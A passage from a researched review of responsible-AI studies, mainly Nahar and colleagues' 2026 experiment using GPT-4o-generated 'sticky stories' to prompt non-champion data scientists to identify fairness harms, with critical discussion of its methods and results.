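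But the auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes. This is a serious drawback because practitioners turned to users for judgements that their own teams and tools would miss. Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. They also wanted someone to evaluate the auditing agents.

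## An experiment with practitioners who see no need for fairness work

Most practitioners in the earlier studies took part because they already cared about fairness. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied people who didn't. The group, which includes Deng and Holstein, calls people who want to advocate responsible AI (RAI) champions and everyone else non-champions. Some champions are volunteers and others have a formal role. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in *RAI Advocacy*, credit such advocates with keeping the work going in large technology companies, often on top of their official jobs. But non-champions are the majority, so tools that reach only champions will miss most of the people who build models.

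### Box-ticking at one organisation

The researchers first sat in on meetings at a partner technology organisation and interviewed data scientists and members of its governance team. The organisation already had much of what participants in the earlier studies wanted, including templates, training materials and a dedicated team that coached data scientists through the process and followed up on their doubts. It also brought in outside help, including the researchers.

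The data scientists still skipped the fairness sections of the templates, or did the minimum when a manager asked. One team filled in its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. After several meetings about one project, the researchers asked a data scientist what concerns the project might raise. The data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

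Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame, because the data scientists had heard so much about bias by race and gender that they saw no problem in a project that involved neither, and overlooked risks to privacy and safety as well. This is a guess, and tight deadlines could produce the same behaviour. A study of one organisation can't show how common box-ticking is, though a participant in Balayn and colleagues' study made a similar complaint. The study does show that well-supported procedures can fail. Practitioners could also treat fairness questions added to a mandatory privacy review as box-ticking.

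### What makes a story sticky

The researchers tried to motivate practitioners instead of adding another procedure. They drew on a theory from adult education that people revise deep beliefs when something upsets their assumptions and makes them reflect. They took advice on how to do this from *Made to Stick*, Chip and Dan Heath's book about memorable messages, and developed the "sticky story", a short invented account of harm from a practitioner's own system.

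In their opening example, an employee called David is the only person who uses his building's accessibility elevator. The company introduces an AI system to schedule maintenance. The system learns that hardly anyone uses this elevator and delays its repairs in favour of the busy ones. David complains, but the system has marked the elevator "low priority". The elevator breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps him for hours.

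A sticky story should have five qualities:

- **Concrete:** David has a name, and the breakdown happens at a particular event.
- **Severe:** he spends hours stuck in an elevator, which is much worse than a slightly longer wait.
- **Surprising:** few engineers would expect a repair schedule to discriminate against anyone.
- **Relevant:** this story is for a team that builds maintenance software. A team working on something else would get one about its own product.
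- **Diverse:** a set of stories should cover different people and kinds of harm, so that they aren't all about race and gender.

The maintenance system needs no data about disability to put David at a disadvantage, because low usage serves as a proxy for it.

### Generating the stories

When the researchers asked a language model for such stories in a single prompt, the results tended to be generic. They therefore wrote a program that breaks the job into steps, most of which use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The practitioner describes the system, its purpose and a typical use. The program then works roughly as follows:

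1. The model lists people the system could affect, including some the team would probably overlook. For a film recommender, these might be producers, whose income depends on whether it shows their films.
2. It adds details such as age or ethnicity and writes a story for each pairing of a person with a type of harm. The types come from a fixed list that includes unequal access to opportunities and the erasure of minorities.
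3. It writes new stories, using the first batch as examples of what to avoid.
4. The program groups similar stories together and picks from the smallest groups, which are the most likely to contain something unusual.
5. The model makes these stories more concrete and severe. A smaller model checks them and can ask for up to three revisions.
6. The model chooses the two stories with the most severe harm.

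The researchers tested the program by comparing 120 sticky stories with 120 baseline stories of similar length that GPT-4o wrote from a single plain prompt. The stories covered 15 applications, such as voice assistants and demand forecasting.

| | Sticky stories | Baseline stories |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 100% | 2% |
| Severe | 99% | 68% |
| Surprising | 78% | 35% |
| Relevant | 89% | 98% |
| Diversity (average distance in meaning between titles) | 0.156 | 0.098 |

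The sticky stories were somewhat less relevant because a few were so dramatic that they were hard to relate to. They also took 50 seconds to generate instead of nine and used 46 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

GPT-4o did the scoring as well as most of the writing, so its scores might have favoured one kind of story. To check, a researcher rated 30 stories by hand. The two sets of ratings matched closely except on severity, where GPT-4o's ratings were too generous to the baseline stories, so the real gap in severity is probably wider than the table shows.

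The gap in concreteness is weaker evidence of the program's value. The plain prompt apparently asked only for scenarios in which the system harms people, so it's not very surprising that the model left out names and details. A newer model with a fuller prompt might do nearly as well as the program in one step. That would make the program less necessary, but it wouldn't count against the stories.

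### The experiment

Non-champions are unlikely to volunteer for a study of responsible AI, so the researchers advertised one about evaluating machine learning models in general. They received 291 responses and screened out people who showed a strong interest in responsible AI, along with careless or fraudulent entries. They ran the study with 31 people but dropped two because the tool failed to generate baseline stories for them.

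The remaining 29 each assessed a project of their own, using questions from Microsoft's template for responsible AI assessments. One task was to consider how the project might distribute resources or opportunities unfairly, and the other was to consider how its outputs might stereotype, demean or erase people. Everyone did their first task without stories and their second with two stories on screen, thinking aloud throughout. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and whether each person saw baseline or sticky stories. The published averages imply that 13 people saw baseline stories and 16 saw sticky ones.

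| Average per person | Baseline group | Sticky group |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first task (no stories) | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second task (with stories) | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New harm categories in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The sticky group spent about three times as long on the second task as on the first, and twice as long as the baseline group. (The paper's introduction says "10 times more", which doesn't fit these figures.) In total, the sticky group found about 22 new harm categories, meaning kinds of harm that the participant had not listed in the first task, and the baseline group found four.

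The effect was clearest among the six participants who left the harms section blank in the first task. The five who then saw sticky stories all added harms in the second task, while the one who saw baseline stories left it blank again. Another participant first answered the question about stereotyping with "I don't think this applies to this system", but added stereotyping harms after a sticky story reminded them of their wife's country.

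### Whether the stories caused the difference

The task without stories always came first, so practice could explain part of any improvement, and fatigue could have reduced it. The statistical controls adjust for which of the two fairness questions came first, so they can't separate these effects from those of the stories. But the baseline group had the same practice and slowed down by less than a minute, so practice alone is a poor explanation for the sticky group's extra 11 minutes. The design leaves open whether sticky stories would work as well on someone who hadn't just attempted the task without them.

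The sticky group was about two minutes faster on the first task, which inflates its 207% increase. If the group had started at 7.5 minutes like the others and still reached 16.6, the increase would have been 121%. Nahar and colleagues accounted for this by adjusting for each person's time on the first task when they compared times on the second. They also adjusted for experience, awareness of responsible AI and willingness to advocate it. The difference between the groups remained large (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one this big).

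No such adjustment can make time spent a reliable measure of thought. The researchers acknowledge that slow participants may be confused, but they may also have more to read. Participants could ask for up to three extra stories, and one who read all five spent 31 minutes on them.

In the think-aloud recordings, people in the baseline group mostly skimmed, and one asked whether they could copy and paste a scenario as their answer. Only people in the sticky group questioned their own assumptions or revised their views as they talked. But the most common sign of reflection was surprise, which 15 people in the sticky group and two in the baseline group expressed. The researchers had designed the stories to be surprising, so this difference mainly confirms that they succeeded. Whoever classified the comments could probably also tell which kind of story a participant had read.

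New harm categories are a better measure than time, but they also have a weakness, because the researchers used the same classification of harms to generate the sticky stories and to sort participants' answers. A participant could read about the erasure of minorities, write it down and gain a new category without having thought of it independently. Accepting that a risk applies is still progress for a data scientist who had seen none, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to spot risks without help.

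*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2026), a separate experiment, also found that stories widen the range of harms people consider. Participants who worked with stories spread their answers fairly evenly over 17 types of harm, while 79.1% of answers from those without stories concerned privacy or well-being. The study compared stories with no stories, so it doesn't show whether stories need to be sticky.

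Nahar and colleagues' comparison with baseline stories is good evidence that sticky stories work better in a single session. But the sticky stories were more concrete, more severe and more surprising, so the experiment can't show which of these qualities mattered. If concreteness mattered most, companies could use much less dramatic stories.

### Who the participants were

Despite the screening, five of the 29 participants were champions. They engaged seriously with the task in both groups, and the kind of story made little difference to the harms they found. This fits the idea that champions don't need prompting, but five people are too few to establish it.

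The researchers sorted the other 24 by what they said about their past work. Nine knew little about responsible AI but were mostly willing to learn, seven followed their company's rules without much enthusiasm, and six called the subject important but had done little about it. Only two openly dismissed it, though others may have shared that view and been too polite to say so.

Both open sceptics were in the sticky group, so there were no open sceptics outside it to compare them with. One, who worked on code generation, said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest", and spent two minutes on the first task without listing any harms. They found a sticky story "very implausible", but then conceded that a model could favour code written by English speakers, and said they hadn't known that such problems counted as responsible AI.

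The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who are uninformed or half-hearted than about people who are hostile. The data scientists at the organisation the researchers observed might be harder to persuade. They had already sat through coaching and training, whereas the experiment's participants had volunteered for a paid one-hour session with a researcher present.

### After the session

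Two months later the researchers emailed all 29 participants to ask whether they had changed anything. Nine replied, six from the sticky group and three from the baseline group. Those from the sticky group described specific steps, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or having experts review data quality. The baseline replies were vaguer, and one person had changed nothing. These replies are weak evidence of lasting change, because people who had acted were probably more likely to answer and nobody checked their answers. Nahar and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from them.

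They also expect that practitioners who regularly saw extreme stories would grow numb to them. Dramatic stories might draw attention away from harms that build up slowly, and a language model may rely on stereotypes when it invents victims. An implausible story may also lead a data scientist to dismiss the whole subject as silly. In the experiment, though, participants often rejected a story and then used it to think of a more realistic problem in their own project.

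The researchers suggest opening with sticky stories to get people's attention, then moving to calmer analysis, and pairing each story with practical options for what to do next. They admit that it could be hard to persuade companies that reward speed to accept the extra time. Eleven more minutes is not much for one assessment, but the data scientists they had observed were unwilling to spend even the time the existing templates required.
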